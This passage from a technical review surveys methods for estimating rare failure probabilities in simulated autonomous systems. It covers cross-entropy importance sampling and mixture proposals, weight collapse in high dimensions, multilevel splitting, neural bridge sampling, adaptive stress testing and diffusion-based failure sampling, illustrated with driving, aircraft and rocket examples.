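|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03% (0.040) | 7.5% (0.155) | 9.1% (0.228) |
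| 5.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3% (0.047) | 10.5% (0.237) | 22.1% (0.312) |
| 6.5 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01% (0.055) | 22.7% (0.321) | 23.5% (0.329) |

Two components are the right number here, yet the results for K = 2 look as if many runs missed a side. If 45 percent of the estimates were half the true value and the rest were correct, the average would be 23 percent too low and the coefficient of variation would be 0.32, which matches the last row. Safe-ICE shows no sign of this, and at the highest threshold it took 3.9 rounds on average instead of 6.4. (Its deviation of 0.01 percent is partly luck, since an average of 50 such estimates is uncertain by about 0.8 percent.)

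A problem with three failure regions was harder. At the highest threshold, the improved method with K = 3 tended to miss the third region, so its estimate was off by 24 percent even though its coefficient of variation was only 0.074. Safe-ICE was off by 8 percent. Gao and Karniadakis also note that the heavy-tailed part offers little benefit when there are many disturbances.

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, also aim to cover several failure modes. At each stage, they refine a set of proposals using weighted samples from earlier stages.

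### Covering every failure region

None of these mixtures is guaranteed to cover all the failures. A guarantee requires knowing where to place the components. When the most likely failure is a single point, most of the probability of a sufficiently rare event lies near it, and *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) builds on this case. With several failure modes, the proposal needs a set of dominating points.

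For standard Gaussian disturbances, a dominating point a is the most likely failure in its part of the space. Draw a plane through a, perpendicular to the line from the origin. The set must contain enough points that every failure x lies on or beyond at least one of these planes, so that a·(x − a) ≥ 0. For a Gaussian proposal centred on that point, with the nominal covariance, the weight is then

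$$w(x) = e^{-|a|^2/2}\, e^{-a \cdot (x - a)} \le e^{-|a|^2/2} .$$

In a mixture, each component's bound is divided by its share of the mixture. The two-sided example has dominating points at 4 and −4, and an equal mixture of components at those points keeps the weight of every failure below 11 times P. Without the component at −4, a failure at −4 has a weight of about 26 billion.

A black-box simulator doesn't reveal its dominating points. Arief and colleagues therefore learn the failure region with a neural network, in a method called Deep-PrAE:

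1. Collect safe and failing runs with any method, including cross-entropy.
2. Assume that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme still causes one. Every point that is no more extreme than a known safe run, in every disturbance, must then be safe.
3. Train a classifier to separate failures from safe runs, and shift its cutoff until it labels a point safe only if step 2 proves it safe.
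4. Find the dominating points of the region that the classifier labels as failing, by solving a series of optimisation problems.
5. Sample from a mixture centred on these points and estimate the probability of that region.

The learned region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on P. The method counts an unvisited region as failing unless a safe run rules it out, whereas an ordinary estimate in effect counts it as safe. The final estimate still has sampling error, but the bound on the weights limits it. The method requires a known nominal distribution with light tails, and the guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption in step 2.

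In a two-dimensional test, cross-entropy with a single Gaussian underestimated the failure probability by about 50 percent, even though its estimated error was below 5 percent. Deep-PrAE started from the same one-sided samples and still gave valid upper bounds. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two Gaussians also did well in this test.

Arief and colleagues also simulated an automated car following a human driver, with 15 random throttle changes over a minute. At one setting, the classifier needed 42 dominating points, while using the region from step 2 directly required 5,644. To support the monotonicity assumption, they plotted two-dimensional slices through five of the 15 throttle changes. The plots make the assumption plausible but don't prove it for the whole space.

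The guaranteed bound is loose. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) compares this approach with deep importance sampling, which uses a classifier to find the dominating points but uses the tested system itself to determine which of the final runs fail. The comparison covers a car caught between a vehicle cutting in and another following closely, and a traffic-sign classifier given noisy images.

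| Method | Cut-in: runs for 20% relative error | Cut-in: result ÷ reference | Signs: runs for 10% relative error | Signs: result ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 431,210 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep importance sampling | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Upper bound, repeated learning | 40,231 | 2.49 | 199,372 | 9.54 |

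The upper bounds need fewer runs partly because they estimate the probability of a larger, more common event. Deep importance sampling is much closer to the reference but has no guarantee. For the traffic signs, the search for dominating points stopped after 72 hours with 100 points, far fewer than the full number. Plain Monte Carlo found only one misclassification in 100,000 runs, too few to confirm the estimate.

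In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) recommends the upper bound only when a bound is enough, because it becomes loose in high dimensions and it can be hard to guarantee that every failure is contained.

### Checking for missed modes

Without a guarantee, an engineer can repeat the procedure from different random seeds. In the two-sided example, if each restart settles on either side with equal probability, five restarts find both sides 94 percent of the time. But the engineer can't tell from the estimates that there are two sides, because each side gives the same 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and the average is still half the true value. The engineer has to compare where the failures lie, then sample from a mixture of the fitted proposals. Restarts also fail when the easier levels lead every run to the same region, as in the 100 repetitions by Kinnear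 and DiazDelaO.

Their own method repeatedly climbs from a random starting point towards higher S and records the failure it reaches. Each search rejects any point that seems to belong to the same region as an earlier recorded failure, judged by whether S dips at the midpoint between the two. The recorded failures then seed the components of a mixture. In the 100-dimensional version of the two-region problem, the average estimate was 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ with about 9,400 runs, compared with 16,400 runs for the improved cross-entropy method. The midpoint test can mistake one region for several, which wastes runs. By default, the search also stops after about ten recorded failures, so the estimate would almost certainly be too low for a system with a larger number of important failure regions.

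Another check is to start with a wider distribution than the nominal one. With a standard deviation of 3, about 9 percent of runs in the two-sided example fail on each side, so the first sample finds both. But widening can make some failures rarer. If a failure requires ten other disturbances to stay very close to their averages, tripling all the standard deviations makes that combination about 59,000 times less common. A defensive mixture avoids this, but if only 10 percent of runs come from the nominal distribution and the rest from the one-sided proposal, a leftward failure would occur only about once in 316,000 runs.

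Comparing the estimate with plain Monte Carlo at an easier threshold is a more direct test. At a threshold of 3, the two-sided probability is 0.27 percent, and the one-sided proposal gives half of that. About 54 of 20,000 plain runs would fail, enough to show that the estimate is too low. The check works here because both sides contribute equally to the failure probability at every threshold.

Checking the proposal against plain Monte Carlo at an easier level can fail when the balance between the regions changes between that level and the real failure threshold. In the problem with x₁ and x₂, a proposal that covers only the x₂ region gives 2.28 percent at a level of −0.3, where the true value is 2.29 percent. At the real threshold, its estimate is more than 100 times too low. The error becomes clear at −0.1, where the proposal misses 60 percent of the probability, but plain Monte Carlo needs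 about a million runs to produce 80 failures at that level.

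## Weight collapse in many dimensions

Even a proposal that covers every failure mode can give a useless estimate when a run has hundreds of disturbances. The importance weight is a product with one factor per disturbance, so small differences between the proposal and the nominal distribution compound. In bad cases, a single run carries almost all the weight and the other runs hardly affect the estimate.

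### How fast the weights spread

Suppose a run has d independent Gaussian disturbances, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proposal moves every mean to δ. The weight is then

$$w(x) = \exp\left(-\delta \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i + \frac{d\delta^2}{2}\right) .$$

For runs drawn from the proposal, ln w follows a Gaussian distribution with mean −dδ²/2 and variance dδ². The average weight is 1 for any δ, but the average squared weight is

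$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[w(x)^2\right] = e^{d\delta^2} .$$

If the proposal shifts the mean of each of 500 independent Gaussian disturbances by δ = 0.1 standard deviations, the mean squared importance weight is about 148. Doubling δ raises it to about 5 × 10⁸. The median weight falls from 0.08 to 0.00005 while the mean stays at 1, so the mean increasingly depends on rare runs with very large weights.

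The damage depends on whether the shifts help cause failures. In the example where a run fails when one Gaussian disturbance reaches 4, a proposal with mean 4.23 needs about 45,000 runs for a relative error of 1 percent. Suppose the simulator also has 500 disturbances that have no effect on failure, and the proposal shifts each of them by 0.1. The average squared weight of the failures grows by the same factor of 148, and the same relative error requires 8.2 million runs. With shifts of 0.2 it requires about 27 trillion, compared with 316 million for plain Monte Carlo.

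If a run instead fails when the sum of 500 disturbances reaches 89.4, the failure probability is the same. The best proposal then moves each mean by 0.19, and the average squared weight over all runs is about 57 million. But 45,000 runs are still enough, because the failing runs all have small weights. The harm therefore comes from shifts that add variation to the weights without making failures more common, not from the large number of disturbances itself.

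### What happens to the refit

Noise in the refit shifts each irrelevant disturbance by about 1/√n, where n is the number of equally weighted elite samples. With d irrelevant disturbances, these shifts multiply the average squared weight by about e^(d/n). For 500 irrelevant disturbances and 100 elite samples, each shift is about 0.1 and the factor is about e^5, as in the case above.

The next refit uses these weights, so the error grows from round to round. When the weights of 100 elite samples spread this widely, the run with the largest weight typically has about a third of the total, and the effective sample size is about 7. The next fitted means are off by almost 0.4 per disturbance, which raises the average squared weight to about 10³¹. One round later, a single run typically has nearly all the weight, and the fit just reproduces that run's disturbances. A final estimate from such a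 proposal is almost always close to zero.

Using ten times as many runs per round prevents this. With 1,000 elite samples, the factor is about 1.6 after the first round and stays near 3 in later rounds, so the final estimate needs about three times as many runs as it would with a perfect fit. In their motorway study, O'Kelly and colleagues instead limited the growth by bounding how far each parameter could move.

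Fitting a full covariance matrix is much harder. For d disturbances, the means and covariances together have d(d + 3)/2 parameters, or 495 when d = 30. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the smallest variance in a matrix fitted to n samples is about (1 − √(d/n))², by a standard result on random matrices. With 30 disturbances and 100 elite samples, this is 0.2, well below the limit of one half at which the estimate's variance becomes infinite. With 100 elite samples, the smallest fitted variance falls below that limit at about nine disturbances and is zero at 100 or more.

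*Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (El Masri, Morio and Simatos, 2020) reports this collapse in a problem where a run fails if the sum of d Gaussian disturbances reaches 3√d. The failure probability is 1.35 × 10⁻³ for every d. With a full covariance matrix, the errors became significant at about 15 disturbances. At 30 disturbances and 1,000 runs per round, the estimates averaged 5.8 × 10⁻⁸.

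### The coin example

Chan and Kroese consider two explanations for such failures. The proposal family may contain nothing close enough to the ideal proposal, or it may contain a good member that the refit doesn't find. They investigate the second explanation with an example whose best parameters are known exactly.

Each coin lands heads with probability 0.1, and a run fails if at least 60 percent of the coins do. With 80 coins, this is the 80-part system described earlier. The proposal can change each coin's probability separately, and the best value is about 0.6 for every coin. Chan and Kroese compared the usual multilevel method, which raises its threshold in stages, with an improved version that fits the same family of proposals without weights.

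| | 50 coins | 80 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 6.21 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.11 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Runs used by the multilevel fit | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Variance of the multilevel estimate, relative to the improved one | about 1.2 | over 100 |

With 50 coins, most of the multilevel fit's probabilities were between 0.56 and 0.66, close enough for a good estimate. With 80 coins they varied much more. The multilevel estimate of 3 × 10⁻²⁸ had an estimated relative error of 0.3, while Kroese and colleagues obtained 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ from the improved version, with an estimated relative error of 0.01. The multilevel method's 95 percent confidence interval ends at about 4.8 × 10⁻²⁸, far below the true value, so its estimated error was much too small, though large enough to discourage anyone from relying on the estimate.

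Both methods use the same family, so the problem must come from the fitted parameters. The factor e^(d/n) shows roughly how poor the fit was. For 80 coins, a hundredfold increase in variance corresponds to fitting with fewer than about 20 equally weighted runs, although each round supplied at least 100 elite samples. El Masri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Gaussian proposals. When they used the exact best mean and covariance in the sum problem, the estimates stayed accurate up to 60 disturbances, the most they tried in that comparison.

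### Fitting once, without weights

Chan and Kroese's remedy is to draw the fitting sample from the ideal proposal itself. The fit is then ordinary maximum likelihood:

$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(x_i; v), \qquad x_i \sim q^* .$$

The fit uses no intermediate levels or weights, so weight collapse cannot affect it. The final estimate still uses weighted runs from the fitted proposal.

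A Gibbs sampler can draw from q*. It is a Markov chain that starts from a failing run and redraws one disturbance at a time, given all the others. In the 80-coin example, the sampler counts the heads among the other 79 coins before redrawing each coin. If there are at least 48, the run fails whatever this coin shows, so the sampler redraws it with the nominal 10 percent chance of heads. If there are only 47, the coin must be heads for the run to fail. The fitting sample came from ten chains of 1,000 draws each.

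The benefit appears only when there are many parameters to fit. For the project with ten activities, Kroese and colleagues found that the one-step fit gave about the same estimate and relative error as the multilevel method.

The remedy requires a failing run to start from and an efficient way to move between failures. Kroese and colleagues add that the failure measure has to be explicitly available, whereas the standard method needs only its value for each sampled run. With a black-box simulator, an engineer can still propose a small random change, simulate the result and keep the change if the run fails, but every attempt requires a simulation. The 10,000 draws for 80 coins involve 800,000 updates of single coins. If each update took a simulation, the fit would take 16 times as many simulations as the multilevel fit. Changing many disturbances at once takes fewer steps, but the changed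 run is then more likely to be safe. A chain of such changes can also stay in one failure mode indefinitely.

### Fitting fewer parameters

Giving the proposal fewer parameters can also reduce noise. Chan and Kroese's proposal for a loan portfolio needed only five, partly because the variables specific to each loan all share one mean. Even for 1,000 loans and a probability of 2.28 × 10⁻⁹, 50,000 runs gave a relative error of 0.9 percent.

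El Masri and colleagues tested the 250-loan version of this problem with a separate mean for each variable. Their best method had a typical error of 60 percent with 2,100 runs in the final sample. Chan and Kroese's error was 1.1 percent with 50,000 runs, which would be about 5 percent with 2,100. The comparison somewhat favors Chan and Kroese, because they also used several thousand Markov chain draws for the fit. Still, sharing parameters clearly helps when disturbances play similar roles, and it works when the system is a black box. State-dependent proposals share parameters by using the same ones at every time step.

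When the disturbances are not interchangeable, the proposal can change its shape in only a few directions. El Masri and colleagues fit all the means, but fit the variance only along the direction of the fitted mean. If r is the unit vector in that direction and v̂ is the weighted variance of the elite samples along it, the covariance matrix is

$$\hat\Sigma = I + (\hat v - 1)\, r r^{\top} ,$$

which leaves the variance at 1 in every other direction. This takes d + 1 parameters and no gradients or extra simulations. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of 100 estimates in the sum problem, each using about 8,000 runs in total. The last column is the theoretical error of plain Monte Carlo with 8,000 runs.

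| Disturbances | Full covariance | One variance per disturbance | Variance along the mean only | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 30% |
| 100 | Did not converge | 7.4% | 4.4% | 30% |
| 300 | Did not converge | 27.6% | 12.6% | 30% |

At 300 disturbances, fitting one variance per disturbance is hardly better than plain Monte Carlo. Fitting a variance only along the mean is about six times as efficient. Combining this with the smooth version of the refit reduces the error further, to 7.3 percent.

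The mean doesn't always point in the right direction. El Masri and colleagues also tested a failure region inside a parabola, where x₁ exceeds 3 + 3x₂². The most important change is to narrow the proposal along x₂, but the fitted mean points along x₁. With 300 disturbances, the typical error was 88 percent, worse than the 66 percent expected from plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. The smooth version had an error of 29 percent. For a much narrower parabola, the basic version did not converge in high dimension. The method also assumes a single failure mode, since the mean of several modes may point at none of them.

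In the sum problem, the best-fitting variance along the mean is also far below one half, so the estimate has infinite variance. The tests would probably not reveal this. Fitting only the means avoids the infinite variance.

### Finding the directions with gradients

Uribe and colleagues choose the directions from the gradient of the failure measure, which shows how S responds to a small change in each disturbance. They use the smooth approximation f(x; s) of the failure indicator and average over the failures:

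$$H = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\left[\nabla \ln f(x; s)\, \nabla \ln f(x; s)^{\top}\right] .$$

The eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues are the directions that most affect whether a run fails, and they span the failure-informed subspace. The proposal differs from the nominal distribution only within this subspace, so all other directions contribute a factor of 1 to the weight.

When the subspace is spanned by the eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues, the best approximation to the smoothed ideal proposal changes only those r directions. Its divergence from the smoothed ideal proposal is at most half the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Uribe and colleagues choose the smallest r for which the estimated bound is below 0.01. They recompute the subspace in every round because new directions can become important as the samples get closer to failure.

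The method was tested on a steel plate with 869 disturbances, of which 868 describe how the stiffness varies across the plate and one is the load. The plate fails if the stress at a chosen point exceeds a limit, which happens with a probability of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The final subspace had about three dimensions. The method took 2,396 runs and 675 gradient evaluations to produce an estimate with a coefficient of variation of 5 percent. Subset simulation, a Markov chain method, took about 16,200 runs to reach 21.5 percent and would need about 300,000 to reach 5 percent.

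This advantage depends on gradients that take little computation. Uribe and colleagues derived an adjoint method that computes the whole gradient from the model's equations. With a black-box model, an engineer would have to estimate each gradient by changing the disturbances one at a time. Estimating 675 gradients this way would take almost 590,000 extra runs, more than subset simulation needs. The failure measure of a driving simulator can also jump when a controller switches actions, and a gradient can't be used to predict such jumps.

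### Sampling in the latent space of a flow

Kruse and colleagues train a normalizing flow on simulated outcomes, such as a vehicle's final position and speed. In the flow's input space, called the latent space, these outcomes approximately follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the cross-entropy method fits the proposal there. Their method needs no simulator gradients.

For a racing car with eight outcome variables, the estimates were 4 percent too low on average, compared with 96 percent too low when the proposal was fitted directly to the outcomes. For an F-16 with 12 variables, the corresponding errors were 61 percent and almost 100 percent.

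These results are weak evidence about weight collapse, because 12 dimensions is not many. A flow also has as many latent variables as original ones, so it makes the distribution easier to fit without reducing the number of parameters. Training the flow for the F-16 took a million simulated runs. The failure probability was 0.43 percent, so about 4,300 of those runs would have failed, and counting them would estimate the probability with a relative error of 1.5 percent.

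The flow is more useful if the engineer wants to test several definitions of failure with the same simulated data, an advantage Kruse and colleagues mention. They define a failure as an outcome inside an ellipsoid around points specified beforehand, so changing the definition requires no new simulations. But a million training runs would contain only about one example of a one-in-a-million failure, so the estimate would depend on how well the flow extrapolates.

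### Guiding the proposal with a surrogate

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, researchers can use a surrogate, a fast statistical model of the simulator, to choose where to sample. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts S for untried disturbances and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The predictions and uncertainties are used to compute π(x), the probability that x leads to failure. The proposal approximates a density proportional to p(x)π(x)^0.97, mixed with a gradually shrinking share of the nominal distribution. Each batch of new runs improves both the surrogate and the proposal.

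The final estimate combines M cheap predictions with N real runs. With Ŝ for the surrogate's prediction of S, it is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat S(\tilde x_j) \ge \gamma\}\, w(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\mathbf{1}\{S(x_i) \ge \gamma\} - \mathbf{1}\{\hat S(x_i) \ge \gamma\}\right) w(x_i) .$$

The first sum estimates the probability that the surrogate predicts a failure, and the second corrects for its wrong predictions. In a model of a rotating shaft with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, the estimate came close to the reference value with fewer than 100 simulator runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs for a relative error of 10 percent.

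The method works with a black box and needs no gradients, but Renganathan and Booth tested it only on problems with two to five inputs. They state that the Gaussian process and their approximation of the proposal both scale poorly with the number of inputs. The correction can also miss errors, because it depends on real runs landing where the surrogate is wrong. With 100 runs, a small failure region missing from the surrogate would probably go undetected.

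Surrogates therefore suit a black box with few inputs, such as the initial gap and speed in a cut-in. With hundreds of disturbances and no gradients, it is more practical to share parameters where possible, leave most variances at their nominal values, and use at least two elite samples per fitted mean.

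## Other ways to reach rare failures

The cross-entropy method needs a suitable proposal family and importance weights, and both cause problems when a run has many disturbances. Splitting methods estimate the same probability without either. Adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling find failures but do not estimate how often they occur.

### Splitting: copying the dangerous runs

Multilevel splitting, which goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, approaches failure through rising levels, γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K = γ. The failure probability is the chance of reaching the first level, multiplied by the chance of reaching each later level from the one before:

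$$P = \Pr[S \ge \gamma_1] \prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr[S \ge \gamma_k \mid S \ge \gamma_{k-1}] .$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. At each level, the analyst discards the runs that fell short, copies the rest until there are N runs again, and changes the copies at random. Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, makes these changes with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

Take the example where a run fails when a Gaussian disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1 reaches 4, and use the levels 2, 3 and 4. A suitable random change replaces x with x′ = 0.8x + 0.6z, where z is a new draw from the nominal distribution. If x′ is below the current level, the copy keeps its old value. A copy at 2.3 with z = 0.9 moves to 2.38, but with z = −0.5 it would fall to 1.54, below level 2, so it stays at 2.3. Repeating this step spreads the copies out according to the nominal distribution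 above the level. With 1,000 runs per level, typical counts are:

| Level | Runs | Runs that reach the level | Estimated factor | Exact factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 nominal runs | 23 | 0.023 | 0.0228 |
| 3 | 1,000 changed copies of the 23 | 59 | 0.059 | 0.0593 |
| 4 | 1,000 changed copies of the 59 | 23 | 0.023 | 0.0235 |

The product is 3.12 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. If the copies were independent, the squared relative error would be approximately

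$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1 - p_k}{N p_k} ,$$

where pₖ is the factor for level k. Here this gives a relative error of 32 percent, while 3,000 plain runs would have only a one in eleven chance of containing any failure.

Splitting would take about 3 million runs to reduce the error to 1 percent with these levels, or 1.7 million with six well-spaced ones. It does worse in practice than these figures suggest, because copies of the same run resemble each other and each random change requires another simulation. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that splitting's efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. For the same error, plain Monte Carlo needs 316 million runs and the cross-entropy method needs 48,000, including fitting.

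Splitting needs no weights and no assumptions about the shape of the failure region. It can still lose a failure mode if most of the runs that reach the easier levels belong to another one. In the two-region problem of Kinnear and DiazDelaO, only 0.5 percent of the nominal runs above the level −0.3 belong to the region that contains most failures. A set of 1,000 copies would include about five runs from that region, but a set of 100 would include none at least 60 percent of the time.

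### Restarting from a saved state

A different form of splitting saves the simulator's state when a run reaches a level, then runs copies from that state, each with new random disturbances. This requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, but not a formula for the nominal density.

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies it to two automated cars that move into the same gap from opposite sides. In the paper, "situation awareness" means what one car knows about the other. When the cars come close enough, one of them learns that the other is changing lanes. After a random reaction delay, that car calculates the time to collision and turns back if it is 10 seconds or less.

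Each car has six nested ellipses around it, and a run reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses of that size touch. The smallest ellipse just encloses the car, so contact between the two smallest ellipses counts as a collision. Each trial used 100 runs. If 30 of them reached a level, for example, the method would make three copies of each and one extra copy each of ten chosen at random.

| Size of the awareness zone, relative to the smallest ellipse | Splitting, average of 100 trials | Plain Monte Carlo |
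|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

Enlarging the zone by 10 percent makes a collision about 350 times less likely. The first two rows support the splitting estimates, but the third casts some doubt on them. The plain estimate of 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ suggests 79 collisions in a million runs. If the third row also used a million runs, it should have produced about eight collisions, with only about a one in 2,000 chance of none. The splitting estimate may be too high there, or the plain sample may have been smaller. Zaker and colleagues do not report how much the trials varied. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from a competition between verification tools, adopts the scenario as a benchmark and repeats these results.

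### Testing openpilot

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used splitting to test openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which was installed in more than 4,500 vehicles at the time. Each simulation ran for up to 10 seconds on a kilometre of motorway with five other vehicles. The disturbances included starting positions and speeds, the other drivers' behaviour and the weather. As in the earlier motorway study, the failure measure was the negative of the shortest time to collision.

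Seven repetitions of splitting, each starting with 450 runs, were compared with equally large plain Monte Carlo samples. Plain Monte Carlo was more precise for events with a probability above about one in 1,000. For the rarest events, with a time to collision of at most 0.1 seconds, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10. In theory, splitting with six levels and independent copies would reduce it by a factor of about 75 for events this rare.

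Next, they trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting found and used it as an importance sampling proposal. The variance was about 100 times smaller than with plain Monte Carlo, even when plain Monte Carlo was given extra runs to match those used for splitting. The study includes no cross-entropy baseline.

About one run in 10,000 had a time to collision below 0.1 seconds. At roughly 200 metres per run, that is one such event per 1,250 miles. These events include very close calls as well as crashes. The reference sample of about 160,000 plain runs would contain only about 16 of them, so its estimate of their rate has a relative error of about 25 percent.

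Many of the failures occurred in heavy rain or direct sunlight. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of this uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed the problem. The simulation had no radar, which most cars with openpilot use, so some of the crashes might not happen on the road.

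### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replaced the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty on safe runs:

$$\rho_k(x) = p(x) \exp\left(-\beta_k \max\{0,\, \gamma - S(x)\}\right) .$$

At β = 0, this is the nominal density. As β grows, the distribution puts less probability on safe runs and approaches the ideal proposal. At each stage, the method raises β, resamples the runs in proportion to ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁, and moves them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses gradients. The gradient of S steers the runs towards failure.

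Let Zₖ be the integral of ρₖ, so that Z₀ = 1. The failure probability is Z_K multiplied by the share of runs that fail at the last stage. To find Z_K, the method multiplies the ratios between successive stages, each of which it estimates from the runs of both:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\left[\sqrt{\rho_k(x)/\rho_{k-1}(x)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}(x)/\rho_k(x)}\right]} .$$

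This is bridge sampling, which is accurate when the two distributions overlap well. A normalizing flow improves the overlap by mapping both distributions close to the same standard Gaussian.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a small car that must climb a hill, two rocket designs landing in gusty wind, and two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car. They gave every method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The table shows typical relative errors, converted from their mean-square errors over ten trials.

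| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without the flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing network 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing network 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

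These errors correspond to a mean-square error 2 to 7 times smaller than splitting's. On the hill-climbing car, splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo because the failure region has an irregular shape that small random changes explore slowly. The racing figures measure only the scatter between trials, since the reference probabilities were uncertain. These results also include no comparison with cross-entropy.

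The method's main restriction is that it needs a gradient, which a black-box driving simulator rarely provides. For the racing car, the gradient came from a surrogate model instead.

Waymo acquired Trustworthy AI, the company behind the openpilot study, in 2021, according to The Org's profile of Aman Sinha, one of the company's founders. Later methods trained normalizing flows directly as importance sampling proposals. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes several, including one that fits a sequence of flows to nested events. Helal and Elvira combined the nested levels of subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling.

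Much recent work on testing driving systems looks for dangerous scenarios instead. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature with 21 practitioners at a car company. They selected 16 studies on how to test end-to-end systems, which use learned models to turn sensor data into driving decisions. All 16 focused on generating critical scenarios.

### Adaptive stress testing

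Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances at each time step. The adversary receives a reward of ln p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step and a large penalty if the run ends safely. The penalty often increases with the run's distance from failure. For a failing run, the rewards add up to the log density of its disturbances, so with a large enough penalty, the best strategy is to cause the most likely failure.

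*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The tests found several categories of near mid-air collisions, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars and reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures, more efficiently, than a tree search did.

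Once the adversary can reliably cause the most likely failure, it gains no further reward by finding a second failure mode. It produces a set of examples, often variations on one pattern, but doesn't estimate how much probability they represent.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples through many small corrections. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train one to generate whole sequences of disturbances with a requested value of S. The method, DiFS, resembles the cross-entropy method:

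1. Simulate runs from the nominal distribution, train the model on their disturbances and scores, and set the level at the lowest score among the top 30 or 50 percent.
2. Ask the model for disturbances with scores between the current level and γ, and simulate them to find their actual scores.
3. Raise the level to the lowest score among the top 30 or 50 percent of the new runs, but no higher than γ.
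4. Retrain the model on runs from all rounds that score above a rising cutoff, and repeat from step 2 until the level reaches γ.

The model is retrained on runs from its earlier versions without importance weights, so the failures it generates may not have the right relative frequencies. Estimating P would also require the density of each generated sequence, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model because many paths of corrections can lead to the same sequence.

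Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing and a cross-entropy proposal made of two Gaussians. Each method used 100,000 simulations on the two largest problems, a lunar lander with 400 disturbances and an F-16 with 1,200. Coverage is the share of known failures that have a generated failure nearby.

| Method | Lander: runs that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: runs that fail | F-16: coverage |
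|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy, two Gaussians | 0% | – | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

The lander fails with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Collecting its known failures took 2 billion plain simulation runs, or 520 days on one processor. Stress testing made the lander fail more often than any other method did but covered almost none of its failures, so a high failure rate doesn't mean that a method covers the failures well. On the F-16, DiFS took 7.6 hours and the cross-entropy method took 0.7 hours.

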